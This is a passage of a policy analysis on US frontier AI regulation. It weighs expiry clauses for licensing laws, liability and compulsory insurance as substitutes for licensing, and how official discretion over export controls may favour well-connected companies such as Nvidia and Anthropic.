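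A legislature could write a licensing law that expires when progress stops. The law could use the plateau test suggested earlier, which is based on Epoch AI's index, but stay in force while models' scores for hacking or biological weapons are still rising.

Even with that exception, the clause could end a licence while dangerous models were still spreading to more developers. Companies could also try to influence the result. A leading developer that benefited from the licence might release a small improvement just before the deadline, while one that disliked the licence might hide its best model from the evaluators.

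If Amodei's speed limits slowed AI development enough, the index would stop rising, the expiry clause would end the limits, and development would speed up again. Any expiry clause in a law meant to slow AI development would therefore need an exception for slowdowns caused by the law itself.

A fixed expiry date would avoid arguments about measurement and require Congress to vote again to keep the law. But it would also let the companies organise their lobbying around that date, and a divided Congress might let a useful law lapse. Expiry would do less damage if it ended only the power to refuse a model and left the testers and reporting duties in place, so that the government could see whether the danger was returning.

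### Liability as a substitute

Under product liability and negligence law, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission but must pay for harm it is legally responsible for. This avoids the wait for approval, the official's veto and the fixed cost of an application. American common law already requires companies to take reasonable care, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that people disagree about whether frontier regulation should replace that liability or make use of it. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in force, so people should still be able to bring ordinary negligence suits.

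The threat of a lawsuit can work well against harms that a company can afford to repair, but it is much weaker against a catastrophe, because compensation cannot undo deaths and a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A developer with $500 million in assets can lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. A developer with $500 billion would expect to lose $500 million a year.

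Liability would therefore restrain the smallest developers least. That might help them compete, but for the wrong reason, since the public would bear nearly all of the risk they created. Liability would also be hard to enforce against a small company that published a model's weights, because victims would have to trace the harm to the model and explain why the criminal who misused it was not solely to blame.

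Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims, though even a very large policy would cover only part of a $1 trillion loss. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so they might charge entrants heavily or refuse to cover them. An insurer's refusal would keep a company out as effectively as a regulator's refusal to license it.

Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has called for liability rules alongside compulsory incident reports and a government power to stop catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. That combination makes sense for the most dangerous models, because the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company that does not expect to pay for the disaster it causes. Liability alone may be enough for milder harms, and it would be a lower barrier to new entrants than a licence.

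### Compared with having no statute

Even without a federal licensing law, entrants face official discretion. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic got out of the Commerce Department's export-control directive within weeks by negotiating informally, and OpenAI got out of its own restrictions the same way.

Anthropic may have lost little by negotiating, since a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could also have lasted more than six weeks. A company without Anthropic's contacts would probably gain more from a written finding, a hearing and an order with an expiry date, though no such company has yet had to negotiate.

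Lau and colleagues summarise two episodes in the department's control of chip exports that offer more evidence of how good connections might help a company. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with President Trump. *The New York Times* also reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. This does not prove that Nvidia's influence caused either decision, but few small companies could have lobbied the president for months.

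Passing a law is not enough to prevent favouritism, since chip exports are already licensed under a statute. The law also has to limit what officials may consider and make them explain their decisions. The FRONTIER Act does some of this by making its emergency procedure the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed on that ground outside the procedure. Officials could still try to avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government. The export-control directive might have survived on that basis.

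A published rule with these protections would probably treat entrants more fairly than the current arrangement. But a vaguely worded licence might be no fairer, because it would give officials the same discretion over every applicant that they have so far used against a few leading companies.
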